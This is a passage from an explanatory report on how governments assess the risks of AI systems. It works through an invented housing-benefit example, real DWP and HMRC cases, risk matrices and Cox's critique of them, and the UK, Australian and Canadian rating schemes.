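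The middle term depends on how the organisation uses the system. Srivastava and Sah show that this term equals the probability that someone or something acts on the faulty output, provided that acting on it always causes harm. A department can estimate that probability from facts such as how fast its staff detect a mistake and whether they can override it. In the housing example, the probability for late payments is 1 because the department suspends payment on every flag.

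Their assumption doesn't hold for lost homes, since most wrongly suspended claimants keep theirs. The department has to add the vulnerability of the people affected, and it has to multiply by the number of claims to get a yearly total:

claims checked × error rate × share of errors not caught in time × share of those affected who lose their homes = 100,000 × 1% × 100% × 2% = 20 lost homes a year

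If caseworkers caught half the wrong flags before payments stopped, at the same rate for everyone, the total would fall to 10. Whether real reviewers catch that many would have to be measured.

Multiplying averages can badly underestimate harm when errors fall disproportionately on vulnerable people. As before, suppose that 6,000 of the claims come from people with irregular earnings, who suffer 300 of the 1,000 wrongful suspensions. Suppose also that a suspension leads 5% of the people affected in this group to lose their homes, and about 0.7% of those affected in the rest of the population. That makes 15 lost homes in the small group and about 5 in the large one, or 20 in total. But if the department estimated vulnerability from a survey of all its claimants, it would find that the average claimant had about a 1% chance of losing their home if suspended. Multiplied by 1,000 suspensions,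 that predicts only 10 lost homes. The department would need to do the calculation for each group separately.

People can also easily put unsupported numbers into a formula like this. Srivastava and Sah illustrate their formula with Knight Capital, a trading firm that lost $440 million in 45 minutes in 2012 after a faulty software deployment. They assume a maximum possible loss of $500 million and a 0.9 probability that a failure turns into harm, and infer that the deployment had about a 98% chance of failing. One loss isn't enough evidence for that estimate. If the firm had made a hundred similar deployments without trouble, the natural estimate would be close to 1%.

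### When live use differs from the trial

Even a carefully measured error rate applies only to the conditions of the test. In a pilot of an algorithm that picks housing-benefit claims for review, Britain's Department for Work and Pensions found that two out of three high-risk claims were being paid the wrong amount. The campaign group Big Brother Watch obtained the department's data and reported in *DWP algorithm mistakenly flags 200,000 people for possible fraud and error* (2024) that the figure was only one in three after three years of real use. An assessor who relied on the pilot would have expected a third of reviews to be unnecessary, but two thirds were.

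A similar drop occurred when HMRC, the British tax authority, matched child-benefit records with travel data to find parents who had moved abroad. The matching did not use machine learning, but auditors examined it in unusual detail. The National Audit Office's *HMRC’s use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026) estimates that 54% of the matches HMRC investigated in its 2024 pilot were ineligible, compared with 38% in the first rollout in 2025.

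HMRC changed the process between the pilot and the rollout. In the pilot, experienced staff checked payroll records for signs that a parent was still working in Britain, and dropped 12% of matches before contacting anyone. HMRC couldn't get enough experienced staff for the rollout and thought the check too complicated for temporary workers, so it moved the check to the end of the process. It also searched five years of travel data instead of one. HMRC suspended payments as soon as it opened an enquiry, and 59% of cases in the rollout turned out to be eligible or were dropped after payroll checks. Applying that rate to the 23,794 enquiries gives about 14,000 claimants. Many people in Northern Ireland were affected because they had flown out and come home through Ireland, so the flight data didn't record their return.

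The National Audit Office warns that the two percentages are hard to compare because the process changed. HMRC attributes the difference to letting people confirm their eligibility by phone without documents. Whatever the cause, the pilot rate was a poor forecast for the changed process, and HMRC did not formally assess the risks of the changes. The pilot itself found 61% of enquiries ineligible but 54% of matches, because the second figure includes matches that staff dropped early.

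The share of flags that are wrong can also change when the software and the procedure stay the same. Suppose again that 5,000 housing claims are unsound, and the system catches 4,000 of them while wrongly flagging 1,000 of the 95,000 valid ones. The department then introduces a clearer claim form, which halves the number of unsound claims. The system's error rates for unsound and valid claims stay the same, so it catches 2,000 of the 2,500 unsound claims and wrongly flags about 1,030 of the 97,500 valid ones. One flag in three is now wrong, up from one in five, so a caseworker who learned to trust the flags before the form changed is now more likely to be misled by one.

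The UK Government advises teams to reassess risks after trials and when the underlying model changes. Given HMRC's experience, it would also be sensible to reassess them when staffing, data coverage or the order of checks changes.

### Following a harm step by step

Nuclear and aerospace engineers also have to estimate the likelihood of accidents that have rarely or never happened. Their method, probabilistic risk assessment, breaks an accident into a chain of more common events whose probabilities are easier to estimate. They may draw a fault tree, which starts with the accident and works back to its possible causes, or an event tree, which starts with an initial fault and follows what could happen next.

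One branch of an event tree for the housing system could follow the 300 claimants with irregular earnings. Each probability is conditional on the step before, and all the figures are invented.

| Step | Best estimate | Plausible range | Claimants remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| The department wrongly suspends payment | – | – | 300 |
| The claimant can't cover the rent | 25% | 15–40% | 75 |
| The landlord starts eviction proceedings | 40% | 20–60% | 30 |
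| The arrears arrive too late to stop the eviction | 50% | 30–70% | 15 |

Multiplying the lowest values gives about 3 lost homes, and multiplying the highest gives about 50. The estimates are unlikely to all be wrong in the same direction, so analysts usually run a Monte Carlo simulation. It draws a value from each range and multiplies them, then repeats this thousands of times to produce a distribution of results. Analysts can also use the tree to see where to intervene. For example, an emergency payment within a week would reduce the last probability without requiring the developers to change the model.

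According to the workshop report *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), the main difficulty in applying this method to AI is that it assumes analysts can specify in advance how a system might fail. Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, add that engineers can't divide a neural network into parts with known failure rates, as they can a power grid. A capable AI system may also find routes to harm that nobody included in the tree. This concern applies mostly to general-purpose systems. A housing model that outputs only a flag can behave in fewer unexpected ways, although the people and records around it can still cause many unexpected problems.

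Wisakanto and colleagues adapt the method by using a taxonomy to search broadly for hazards, tracing each path from the system to people or society, and recording the assumptions and uncertainty at each step. They prefer "a mediocre answer to the right question" to a precise answer about a less important risk. Assessors choose probability bands that span orders of magnitude, such as 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000, rather than exact probabilities.

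For severe harms, bands like these would be considerably better than the British scale. In the UK toolkit, a 4% chance and a 0.02% chance of losing a home both count as "rare", although over 100,000 claims the first would mean 4,000 lost homes and the second 20.

Analysts can also choose how much uncertainty to present. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) describes levels of analysis ranging from identifying the worst case to drawing a family of risk curves. For the housing department, one curve could show the probability of losing more than 10, 50 or 100 homes in a year, and the other curves would show how much that probability depends on disputed assumptions.

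### A quantitative model of AI-assisted cyberattacks

One of the most developed attempts to put numbers on AI risk concerns criminals and states that use AI for hacking. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, built nine models of different kinds of attack, including ransomware and disruption of infrastructure. Each one estimates yearly economic damage from four inputs:

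number of attackers × attempts per attacker per year × probability that an attempt succeeds × damage per successful attack

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10 groups each make 20 attempts a year, 5% of attempts succeed, and each success causes $1 million in damage. The expected damage is $10 million a year. If AI raised each of these four numbers by 20%, the expected damage would slightly more than double, because 1.2⁴ is about 2.07.

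The team first estimated each input for attackers who make little or no use of AI, using threat reports, past cases and expert review. They broke the probability of success down by attack step. To estimate how much AI adds, they used two sets of test tasks, Cybench and BountyBench. They asked experts to imagine that a given task was the hardest an AI could reliably do, then estimate each input for attackers with access to that AI. Nine cybersecurity experts did this for one of the nine risk models. For broader coverage, the team used language models acting as experts, and a human expert checked the resulting values for implausible ones. The team then combined the estimates in a Monte Carlo simulation.

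In seven of the nine models, the best AI systems of 2025 raised the expected damage above the level without AI. The estimates were significantly higher still for an AI that could reliably do all the test tasks. No single input explained most of the increase across the models.

The estimates were very uncertain. The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage, than about probabilities, which can't go above 100%. They also disagreed more as the tasks got harder, so the estimates were least certain for the most capable AI. The language models roughly matched the humans on probabilities, but they often gave lower figures for quantities and expressed less uncertainty. A narrower range isn't evidence of better knowledge, which is a reason for caution about replacing experts with these models. The team advises against using the exact numbers for decisions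 yet. The comparisons, such as which steps of an attack AI helps with most, are probably more useful.

### How well experts estimate probabilities

People are often too sure of their estimates. Marc Alpert and Howard Raiffa asked Harvard students for ranges that they were 98% sure contained the true answers to factual questions. The true answer fell outside the range about four times in ten, instead of about one time in fifty. But Allan Murphy and Robert Winkler found in the 1970s that American weather forecasters were well calibrated. When they gave a 70% chance of rain, it rained about 70% of the time.

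Forecasters find out the next day whether they were right, but a housing officer who estimates that 2% of suspended claimants will lose their homes may never hear what happened to any of them. The department's experts are therefore likely to estimate more like the students than the forecasters, unless somebody follows up the cases and tells them the results.

In the IDEA protocol, which Murray and colleagues use in their methodology, experts first make estimates alone, then discuss them and revise them privately. An analyst then combines the final answers. For each question, an expert gives a lowest and a highest plausible value, a best guess, and their confidence that the true value lies within that range. This procedure is meant to reduce overconfidence and to stop the most senior person from determining everyone's estimates.

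Murray and colleagues also ran a small test of their reviewing process. They sent twelve probabilities to a cybersecurity expert, after secretly falsifying three of them and the reasons given for those three. The expert objected to all three. This is encouraging, but the test involved only one expert in one field, and spotting an implausible number is easier than producing an accurate one.

Nuclear regulators have long relied on expert estimates, and *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) cites the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission as a successful example. However, serious reactor accidents are so rare that regulators can hardly check the final probabilities against experience. The housing department can check its estimates within months. Suppose its experts initially estimate that 5% of wrongly suspended claimants will lose their homes,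 and the department gives this estimate as much weight as 100 observed cases. It then follows 200 such claimants and finds that 4 lost their homes. A Bayesian update, which combines the earlier estimate with the new data, gives (5 + 4) / (100 + 200), or 3%.

### Incident databases as base rates

Forecasters usually start with a base rate, which is how often something has happened in similar cases. Public databases hold thousands of AI incidents that could help estimate one, but Mengesha and colleagues point out that the number of incidents depends on how often harm occurs per use, how much people use AI, and how often someone reports the harm. A tenfold rise in reports could mean that AI has become more dangerous, that it has become more common, or just that journalists are more interested in it.

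The entries also differ greatly in size. The AI Incident Database's single entry for the British housing-benefit algorithm, *Incident 738*, covers more than 200,000 wrongly flagged claims. Mengesha and colleagues had the same problem when they looked for cases in which chatbots encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. They found two entries for 2024, with one case each, and twelve for 2025, which together represented between 10,014 and 110,025 cases because a few entries summarised large numbers of conversations.

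Most entries come from news reports, which creates further biases. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 incidents, notes that the databases miss unreported incidents and over-represent large, English-speaking AI companies. The bias can also change over time. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a paper on AI insurance, describes how public attention increases reporting, while individual incidents may get less coverage as AI becomes routine. Compulsory reporting may not fix this. The AI Act requires companies to report serious incidents to the authorities, but Mengesha and colleagues note that nobody is required to combine or publish the reports.

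The housing department can still use an incident database to find branches for an event tree that the team hadn't thought of, and a verified count sets a minimum for the total harm. Trends may also be informative if the share of cases reported stays stable. If journalists pick up one case in ten every year, a rise from 100 to 150 reports means that cases rose by 50%. The department would have to compare the harm with the amount of use to find out whether the system itself has got worse. For example, if claims rose from 100,000 to 150,000 and wrongful suspensions from 1,000 to 1,200, more people would be harmed, but the rate of wrongful suspensions would have fallen from 1% to 0.8%.

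Even *Incident 738* provides a poor base rate for the invented housing system, because the British algorithm triggered reviews, while the invented department stops payments. The British figures could help estimate how many flags will be wrong, but they provide little evidence about how many tenants will lose their homes.

### When nobody can estimate the likelihood

Some assessors would prefer to leave likelihood out when they have no good evidence for it. A made-up figure of 3% looks like a measurement, and a team that wants its project approved can use it to put a severe harm in the lowest risk band. Severity is often easier to establish. For example, a department may not know how many families will lose their homes, but it knows how serious that loss would be. These assessors therefore consider it safer to base the safeguards on severity.

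Almost any system has a terrible worst case. A program that sorts the department's post could misplace a letter about an eviction, and the family could end up homeless. If the assessment ignores likelihood, the post sorter needs the same safeguards as the system that stops people's payments, and the department has less time to examine the payment system, which matters more. Officials would probably exempt the post sorter, but they would be relying on an estimate of likelihood that they never had to write down or defend. Murray and colleagues argue that numbers make disagreements easier to find and mistakes easier to correct. It is much easier to show that a prediction was wrong if it said damage would rise tenfold than if it said damage would rise "significantly".

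A range is usually better than a falsely precise number or no number. Mengesha and colleagues recommend abstaining when the plausible range spans more than two orders of magnitude, or when experts can't agree on a range. An assessor could then reasonably rely on severity instead. When the range is narrower but covers several bands, the Digital Transformation Agency's rule of choosing the higher risk rating when uncertain also works well for likelihood.

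Often the uncertainty doesn't affect the rating. The housing department's event tree gave a range of about 3 to 50 lost homes a year among claimants with irregular earnings. Even at the bottom of that range, the chance of at least one lost home in a year is about 93%, so the harm belongs at level 5 on a yearly scale across the whole range.

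## How severity and likelihood become one rating

Once the housing department has judged how severe and how likely a harm is, it has to combine the two judgements into a single rating that officials can act on. British teams multiply a severity score by a likelihood score, and Australian officers look up the two levels in a grid. Canadian departments add up points from a questionnaire that has no question about probability. The assessor makes some choices under each method, and these can considerably change the rating of the same 1,000 wrongful suspensions.

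### Multiplying scores in the UK

Teams that follow the UK Government toolkit score each risk's likelihood and impact (the toolkit's term for severity) from 1 to 5, then multiply the two scores to get a risk score from 1 to 25. Only 14 values in that range are possible (7 and 11, for example, are not), and very different risks can have the same score. A score of 5 may describe a catastrophic risk with a probability below 5%, or a negligible one that is almost certain to happen.

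A team can choose an impact score from a table of thresholds. A delay of more than 24 hours in getting a service is level 5, "catastrophic", so the six-week suspension is level 5 for delay. A cost to citizens of less than £1,000 is level 1, "negligible", and a cost of more than £100,000 is level 5. Suppose the suspension also costs each claimant £200 in bank charges and late fees. This is level 1 for one claimant but level 5 for all 1,000, who together pay £200,000. The table doesn't specify whether the cost is per person or in total, so the unit can be missing from impact as well as from likelihood.

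If a risk has several outcomes, the team may either calculate a weighted average of their impact scores or use the highest one. Suppose the housing team measures cost per claimant and gives the delay (impact 5) three times as much weight as the cost (impact 1). The overall impact is then 0.75 × 5 + 0.25 × 1 = 4. The final score is 4 if the team measures likelihood per claim (level 1), and 20 if it measures likelihood over a year of claims (level 5). If the team uses the highest impact, the final score is 5 or 25. Using the highest is safer, because a team that averages can lower its score by adding a trivial outcome, without reducing the harm to claimants.

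Teams may also weight whole risks by their importance. In the government's example, a team assessing an internal system may worry less about money and more about whether people can contest a result. Suppose the team scores its financial risk at 12 and its contestability risk at 8. Weights of 0.5 and 1.5 change the scores to 6 and 12, which reverses their order. The new order may be right, but a team that picks its weights after seeing the scores can produce almost any order it wants.

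### Looking up a rating in Australia

The grid below comes from the Digital Transformation Agency's *Threshold assessment*, part of the 2024 pilot of its assessment tool. The agency also published it separately in *Risk assessment for use of AI*. Officers now take the matrix from the current tool's template. If the agency has kept the pilot's grid, the ratings are these:

| Consequence | Rare | Unlikely | Possible | Likely | Almost certain |
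|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insignificant | Low | Low | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Minor | Low | Low | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Moderate | Low | Medium | Medium | Medium | High |
| Major | Medium | Medium | High | High | High |
| Severe | Medium | High | High | High | High |

Severity counts for more than likelihood in this grid. If both scales ran from 1 to 5 and the two scores were multiplied, an unlikely but severe harm and an almost certain but minor one would each score 10. The agency rates the first High and the second Medium, so no set of cut-off points on the multiplied scores could produce the grid. A major or severe harm can't be rated Low, however improbable it is. A team that foresees a major harm therefore can't avoid the full assessment by claiming that the harm will almost never happen, and would have to argue that it isn't major.

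An officer uses the grid once for each of the eight kinds of risk, and the Digital Transformation Agency requires the overall rating to be the highest of the eight. A system with one High and seven Lows is therefore rated High. Averaging the ratings, with Low as 1 and High as 3, would give 1.25, which is close to Low despite the one serious risk. The drawback of using the highest rating is that a system with eight Highs gets the same overall rating as a system with one, so a board comparing two projects has to look at the separate ratings too.

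In the housing example, "major" was the better consequence level for access to services. Across the whole use of the system, a wrongful suspension is almost certain, so the rating is High. If an officer measures likelihood per claim, a wrongful suspension is rare and the rating drops to Medium. If the officer also chooses "moderate" as the consequence level, it drops to Low. The agency's guidance leads to High, because officers must rate likelihood for the use case rather than for a single decision.

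### Adding points in Canada

The Government of Canada divides its questionnaire into six areas that add to a raw impact score and two that add to a mitigation score.

| Area | Questions | Maximum points |
|---|---|---|
| Project | 10 | 22 |
| System | 9 | 17 |
| Algorithm | 9 | 15 |
| Decision | 1 | 8 |
| Impact | 20 | 52 |
| Data | 16 | 55 |
| **Raw impact score** | **65** | **169** |
| Consultations | 4 | 10 |
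| De-risking and mitigation measures | 37 | 67 |
| **Mitigation score** | **41** | **77** |

Each scored answer carries a fixed number of points. In the instructions for a public prototype of the tool, developers at the Government of Canada give an example in which "Yes" has the label "item1-3" and adds three points, and "No" has the label "item2-0" and adds none. The Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (2025) gives the wording of the questions and mentions housing benefits as an example of social assistance. The housing team would have to choose, among other things, whether the effects of a decision are reversible, likely reversible, difficult to reverse or irreversible. It would also rate the possible effects on claimants' rights, dignity, health and economic interests, each from "little to no impact" to "very high impact".

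The impact level depends on the score as a percentage of the maximum. The official bands are in whole percentages, which leaves it unclear where a score of 50.3% belongs. A user who raised the problem on GitHub, a site where developers share and discuss code, converted the bands into points for an older version with a maximum of 126. That user counted 32 points, or 25.4%, as Level II. If anything above 25%, 50% or 75% belongs to the next level, the bands for the current version are:

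| Impact level | Percentage of maximum | Points out of 169 |
|---|---|---|
| I: little to no impact | 0–25% | 0–42 |
| II: moderate impact | 26–50% | 43–84 |
| III: high impact | 51–75% | 85–126 |
| IV: very high impact | 76–100% | 127–169 |

Data can contribute slightly more points than impact. A system with the worst possible scores for impact and type of decision would have 60 points, or 36%, which puts it at Level II unless it scores another 25 points elsewhere. Most systems with such serious effects would probably score some of those points, for instance by using personal information. Still, it is odd that the source of a system's data can matter as much to the rating as its effects on people.

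If the mitigation score is below 80% of the maximum, the department's current score is the raw score. If it is 80% or more, the department deducts 15% from the raw score. The maximum mitigation score is 77, and 80% of that is 61.6, so a department needs at least 62 points to make the deduction.

Suppose the housing system has a raw score of 90, which is 53% of the maximum and puts it in Level III. If the department earns at least 62 of the 77 mitigation points, the current score is 90 × 0.85 = 76.5, or 45% of the maximum, and the system drops to Level II. With fewer points, the score stays at 90 and the system remains at Level III.

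The deduction lowers the level only for systems with raw scores of 43 to 49 points (from Level II to Level I), 85 to 99 (from Level III to Level II), or 127 to 149 (from Level IV to Level III). In these ranges, one extra mitigation point can exempt a department from some of the higher level's duties.

A high threshold prevents departments from getting credit for a few token safeguards. But the points don't have to come from safeguards against the harm that raised the score. Measures for privacy, data quality and fair procedure are worth up to 67 points together, so the housing department could pass the threshold without consulting anyone. Good protection of income records could help lower a score that was high mainly because people may lose their homes. The department also gets the same deduction for having the measures whether they prevent half of the wrongful suspensions or none.

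Two published assessments used older versions of the tool. In one, Canada's immigration department gave a workflow system a raw score of 52 and a mitigation score of 35 (IRCC, 2023). The current score was also 52, so there was no deduction, and the system was at Level II. If the maximum raw and mitigation scores were 126 and 46, as in an earlier Government of Canada version, the system was two mitigation points short of the threshold for a deduction. The deduction would not have changed the level, because 44.2 points out of 126 is still Level II.

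The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* gives an employment-insurance system a raw score of 30, a mitigation score of 29 and a rating of Level I. With the same maximum scores, two more risk points would have put the system at Level II.

### The housing system under each rule

The table brings together the results for the wrongful suspensions.

| Method | What the department enters | Result |
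|---|---|---|
| UK, weighted impact | Impact 4; likelihood 1 per claim or 5 per year | 4 or 20 out of 25 |
| UK, highest impact | Impact 5; likelihood 1 per claim or 5 per year | 5 or 25 out of 25 |
| Australia | Major consequence; rare per claim or almost certain for the whole use | Medium or High |
| Canada | Raw score 90; mitigation score 62 or 61 | Level II or Level III |

Changing the unit of likelihood changes the British score by a factor of five and the Australian rating by one step. It doesn't affect the Canadian result, which depends on a single mitigation point.

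The department could halve its wrongful suspensions without changing any of these ratings. The likelihood levels would stay the same, and in Canada the team could give the same answers about how severe and lasting the effects might be. Ratings like these can help a department decide how closely to examine a system, but they are a poor way to tell whether it is getting safer.

### Cox's critique of risk matrices

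Engineers and managers used risk matrices long before governments applied them to AI, and Louis Anthony Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, examined their mathematics. Cox compared the category that a matrix assigns to a risk with the risk's actual size, meaning its probability (or frequency) multiplied by the loss. He proposed three conditions that a sensible matrix should meet:

- Weak consistency: every risk in the top category is larger than every risk in the bottom category.
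- Betweenness: a slight increase in likelihood and severity can't take a risk straight from the bottom category to the top one.
- Consistent colouring: risks of the same size get the same category, as far as a grid of cells allows.

Eight to Late's *Cox's risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009) explains the result in plainer terms for project managers. If a matrix has at least three rating categories and meets all the conditions, every cell in the lowest likelihood band or the lowest severity band must be in the bottom category, because these bands go down to zero. For example, "rare" includes a probability of one in a billion, at which even a terrible harm has a tiny expected loss.

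Australia's grid meets these conditions fairly well. No Low cell touches a High one, so the grid meets betweenness. Whether it meets weak consistency depends on how much worse each severity level is than the one below. The hardest comparison is between a 60% chance of an insignificant harm, which is rated Low, and a 5% chance of a severe harm, which is rated High. The severe harm is the larger risk if it is more than twelve times as bad as the insignificant one, and few people would dispute that it is.

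The grid fails Cox's condition of consistent colouring. It rates rare harms with major or severe consequences as Medium, and gives the same rating to insignificant harms that are likely or almost certain. To meet the condition, the agency would have to rate a 4% chance of a severe harm as Low, which would be worse for claimants than the current rule. The fault lies in the "rare" band, which is so wide that it covers both a 4% chance and a one-in-a-billion chance.

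A matrix can give the same rating to risks of very different sizes, a general problem Cox calls range compression. The top level for delay in the British table begins at 24 hours and has no upper limit. If the housing department cut the average suspension from six weeks to two days, many claimants could pay their rent on time, but the impact score for delay would still be 5. Cox found that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small share of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, for example less than 10%.

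A matrix can also put risks in the wrong order. The invented risks below use the British bands for likelihood and for financial loss to the department, and each probability covers one year.

| Risk | Probability | Loss | UK score | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A faulty data feed needs replacing | 21% (level 3) | £210,000 (level 4) | 12 | £44,100 |
| The department has to reprint letters | 81% (level 5) | £11,000 (level 2) | 10 | £8,910 |
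| A court orders compensation | 19% (level 2) | £950,000 (level 4) | 8 | £180,500 |
| Claimants' records leak | 4% (level 1) | £10 million (level 5) | 5 | £400,000 |

The data feed scores 12 and the court case 8, although the expected loss from the court case is about four times as large. The leak has the lowest score and the largest expected loss. These four risks form six pairs, and the scores put five of them in the wrong order. Tossing a coin for each pair would put three in the wrong order on average.

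This is what Cox means when he writes that matrices can be "worse than useless". It happens when frequency and severity are negatively correlated, meaning that more severe events tend to be rarer. It could easily happen in a public service, since managers tend to fix faults that are both frequent and serious, which leaves those that are frequent but mild or serious but rare. When frequency and severity rise together, the scores usually rank risks sensibly.

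The same bands can mislead a department about which safeguards to buy. Suppose a £210,000 loss has a probability of 49%, and a new check reduces it to 21%. The expected loss falls by £58,800, but the score stays at 12. Another check then reduces the probability from 21% to 19%. The expected loss falls by only £4,200, but the score drops from 12 to 8. A manager aiming for a lower score would find the second check more attractive, even though it is less useful.

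Cox's remaining objection is that people have to interpret the inputs. If the consequences are uncertain, no objective rule can put them in one severity category, and two users may give opposite ratings to the same risk. The choice between "moderate" and "major" for the wrongful suspensions is an example.

### The defence of matrices and the alternatives

Wall (2011) notes in *The Trouble With Risk Matrices* that matrices are easy to use and intuitively appealing, and that people often defend them as the only approach available. The risk consultant Talbot (2018) argues in more detail that a matrix keeps a workshop on track, brings some consistency to setting priorities, directs decision-makers to the biggest risks, and prompts a discussion that is sometimes more useful than the rating itself. Talbot accepts that inexperienced or biased people, or people with an agenda, can produce misleading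 ratings.

In a separate reply to Cox, Talbot points out that Cox asked people to use matrices with caution and explain the judgements behind them carefully, not to stop using them. Talbot also objects that the only table of consequences in Cox's article is a poor example, and that the article groups probabilities without describing the levels properly.

Better descriptions would partly address the complaint about ambiguous inputs by helping two assessors choose the same cell. They would not prevent the reversals above, which come from the width of the bands and from multiplying level numbers as if they were measurements. The British bands for probability and financial loss have exact limits, yet two assessors who agreed on every figure would still rank the data feed above the court case.

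How much this matters depends on what officials do with the rating. In Australia, the line between Low and Medium determines whether a team completes the rest of the assessment. A team that wrongly rates a risk Medium spends extra staff time, but may notice during the fuller assessment that the risk is small. In a British risk register, a team may use the score to decide which risk to deal with first, so if the scores put two risks in the wrong order, money can go to the wrong one. Talbot's defence is therefore much stronger for screening than for ranking.

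*Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) argues for replacing matrices with fully quantitative assessment. The levels in a matrix form an ordinal scale, which gives only their order. Multiplying makes sense on a ratio scale, such as pounds or lost homes, where 4 is twice 2. Assessors would enter ranges and probability distributions instead of levels, and carry the uncertainty through to the result. The housing department could do this for compensation payments and evictions. Unfair treatment and loss of dignity would be harder to quantify, because any number would be a disputed judgement.

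An easier fix is to keep the levels but make each one ten times the level below, for both likelihood and loss. The team then adds the two level numbers instead of multiplying them, because adding exponents of ten is the same as multiplying the quantities. A risk that scores at least two points higher than another is then always larger, but a one-point difference can still be wrong. In the table of invented risks, the leak would be one likelihood level below the reprinted letters and three loss levels above them, so it would score two points higher. The British method gives the leak half the letters' score.

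A team can also write the expected loss, or the expected number of people harmed, beside the matrix rating. If the two rank the risks differently, someone should explain why. A department may have good reason to put 20 lost homes ahead of a larger total cost spread over thousands of late payments, but it should make that choice openly.

### When assessors don't know the answer

Assessors often have to choose a rating before they have the facts. The Government of Canada tells them to select "the lowest score option" if the answer to a question is unknown. The Digital Transformation Agency tells Australian officers to choose the higher rating if they are uncertain or disagree.

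Suppose the housing team can answer most of the Canadian questions, and its answers add up to 84 points. It has never followed up suspended claimants, so it doesn't know how long the effects last or whether people can reverse them. The correct answers would add 6 points, for a total of 90, which is in Level III. The team follows the instruction and adds nothing for those two questions, so it submits a score of 84, which is 49.7% of the maximum and in Level II. If the department paid to find out what happens to its claimants, its rating would rise by one level.

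The instruction has the opposite effect on the 41 mitigation questions, where points count in the department's favour. A team that doesn't know whether the system keeps an audit trail has to choose the answer with the fewest points, and may miss the 15% deduction as a result. The rule is therefore cautious about safeguards but lenient about risks. It would be cautious about both if the government asked for the highest score on risk questions a team can't answer and kept the lowest for mitigation questions.

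The Canadian rule has some merit early in design, when many answers don't exist yet and giving every gap the highest score could put an ordinary system at Level IV. By the second round, before production, departments should know much more. But the instruction is the same for both rounds, so a team that still hasn't investigated can choose the lowest score.

On a few questions in the 2025 wording, a team can say it doesn't know. It can answer "Unsure" about whether the training data represent the people the system serves, or "Unknown" about the share of clients the system will apply to, but it has to explain why. The Government of Canada lists no points beside these answers, so the wording alone doesn't show whether choosing them raises the score. Readers of the published assessment can at least see from the explanation where the gaps are.

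Suppose the officer measures wrongful suspensions per claim and can't decide whether the consequence is moderate or major. In the pilot's grid, a rare moderate harm is Low and a rare major one is Medium. Under the Australian rule, the officer has to choose Medium, so the department has to complete the full assessment. The department needs this further investigation because it doesn't know how many people will lose their homes.

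This caution adds up across the eight kinds of risk, because the highest rating sets the overall one. Suppose a system deserves eight Low ratings, and an officer has a 10% chance of being unsure between Low and Medium on each. If the doubts are independent, the chance that at least one rating rises to Medium is 1 − 0.9⁸, so about 57% of such systems would go through a full assessment they didn't need. Officers who see this happen often may start to feel less doubt than they should.

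The Australian rule still seems better for a screening step, because a missed assessment can leave claimants without rent money, while an unnecessary one wastes some of the department's time. Canada could have departments calculate the result twice, once with the lowest option for each unknown risk question and once with the highest. This would reduce the problem without overstating every early score. If the housing team's totals were 84 and 92, for example, it would publish "Level II or III" and know which answers it had to find before launch.

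## How expected benefits are weighed and remaining risk is accepted

The housing department knows from the High rating that its claims system could do serious harm. It still has to decide whether catching 4,000 unsound claims a year is worth that harm, and somebody has to accept the risk that remains after safeguards are in place. Governments give officials very different instructions for this step, and the EU's risk-management rule for high-risk systems doesn't mention benefits.

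### Where benefits enter

In Canada, a team states near the start of the questionnaire why it wants to automate, which public needs the system will meet, and whether it considered doing the job without automation. Readers of the published assessment can dispute these answers. However, expected benefits do not lower the impact score, which only mitigation measures can reduce.

Singapore's PDPC suggests that an organisation first choose its commercial objectives for using AI, such as lower costs or more consistent decisions, and then weigh them against the risks. Its corporate values should guide the weighing, and it should record its reasons if it departs from those values. If the cost of using AI ethically would exceed the expected benefits, it should consider a solution without AI. PDPC offers no method for the weighing. If a company follows the advice literally, it compares its own gains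 with risks that fall largely on its customers.

Australia's Digital Transformation Agency tells officers to consider the expected benefits before deciding whether to proceed with a use that has "significant but mitigable risks". It sensibly keeps the benefits out of the risk rating, so officials can't use expected savings to argue for rating a major harm as moderate. But the agency doesn't say how large the benefits need to be to justify proceeding.

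In a data protection impact assessment, an organisation has to show that processing the data is necessary for its stated purpose and that the intrusion is proportionate to that purpose. European judges apply similar tests and can stop a system that fails them. In 2020, a court in The Hague ruled against SyRI, a system that Dutch authorities used to combine personal data and find people who might be committing benefit or tax fraud. The court accepted that fighting fraud was an important aim, but found that the law behind SyRI breached the right to private life, partly because outsiders couldn't check how the system selected people.

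California's rules come closest to an explicit balancing test. A business must identify the benefits of the processing to itself, consumers, other stakeholders and the public, and compare them with the risks to consumers' privacy. An early draft prohibited the processing if the risks outweighed the benefits. The adopted section drops that ban and instead makes restricting or prohibiting such processing the "goal" of the assessment, as the state's privacy statute does. A business that goes ahead after an unfavourable result is therefore acting against that goal. The business's own profit counts as a benefit, so a large enough profit could justify a loss of privacy for people who gain nothing.

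Under memorandum M-25-21, US federal agencies must document the purpose and expected benefit of a high-impact system in its impact assessment before deploying it. They must stop any use that doesn't comply unless they have a waiver. The earlier memorandum M-24-10, from 2024, also directed agencies not to use a system if its benefits did not "meaningfully outweigh" its risks.

### Article 9 of the AI Act

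Article 9 of the AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to manage its risks throughout the system's life. The European Commission's *Article 9*, which incorporates the July 2026 amendments, lists four steps:

1. The provider identifies and analyses known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety or fundamental rights when people use the system as intended.
2. It estimates and evaluates the risks from intended use and from reasonably foreseeable misuse. A caseworker might, for example, treat a flag as proof of fraud.
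3. It evaluates other risks that come to light in data collected after launch.
4. It adopts measures against the risks it identified in the first step.

The provider must first eliminate or reduce risks through design, as far as technically feasible, and then add controls where appropriate for the risks it can't eliminate. It must also give the deployer information and, where appropriate, training. For example, the supplier of the housing system might find that many wrong flags come from income records that arrive a month late. It could redesign the model to ignore out-of-date records, then add a control that automatically restarts a payment if nobody confirms the flag within a week. It would also tell the department which kinds of flag are most often wrong. A warning in the manual wouldn't be enough if it was technically feasible to fix the problem in the model.

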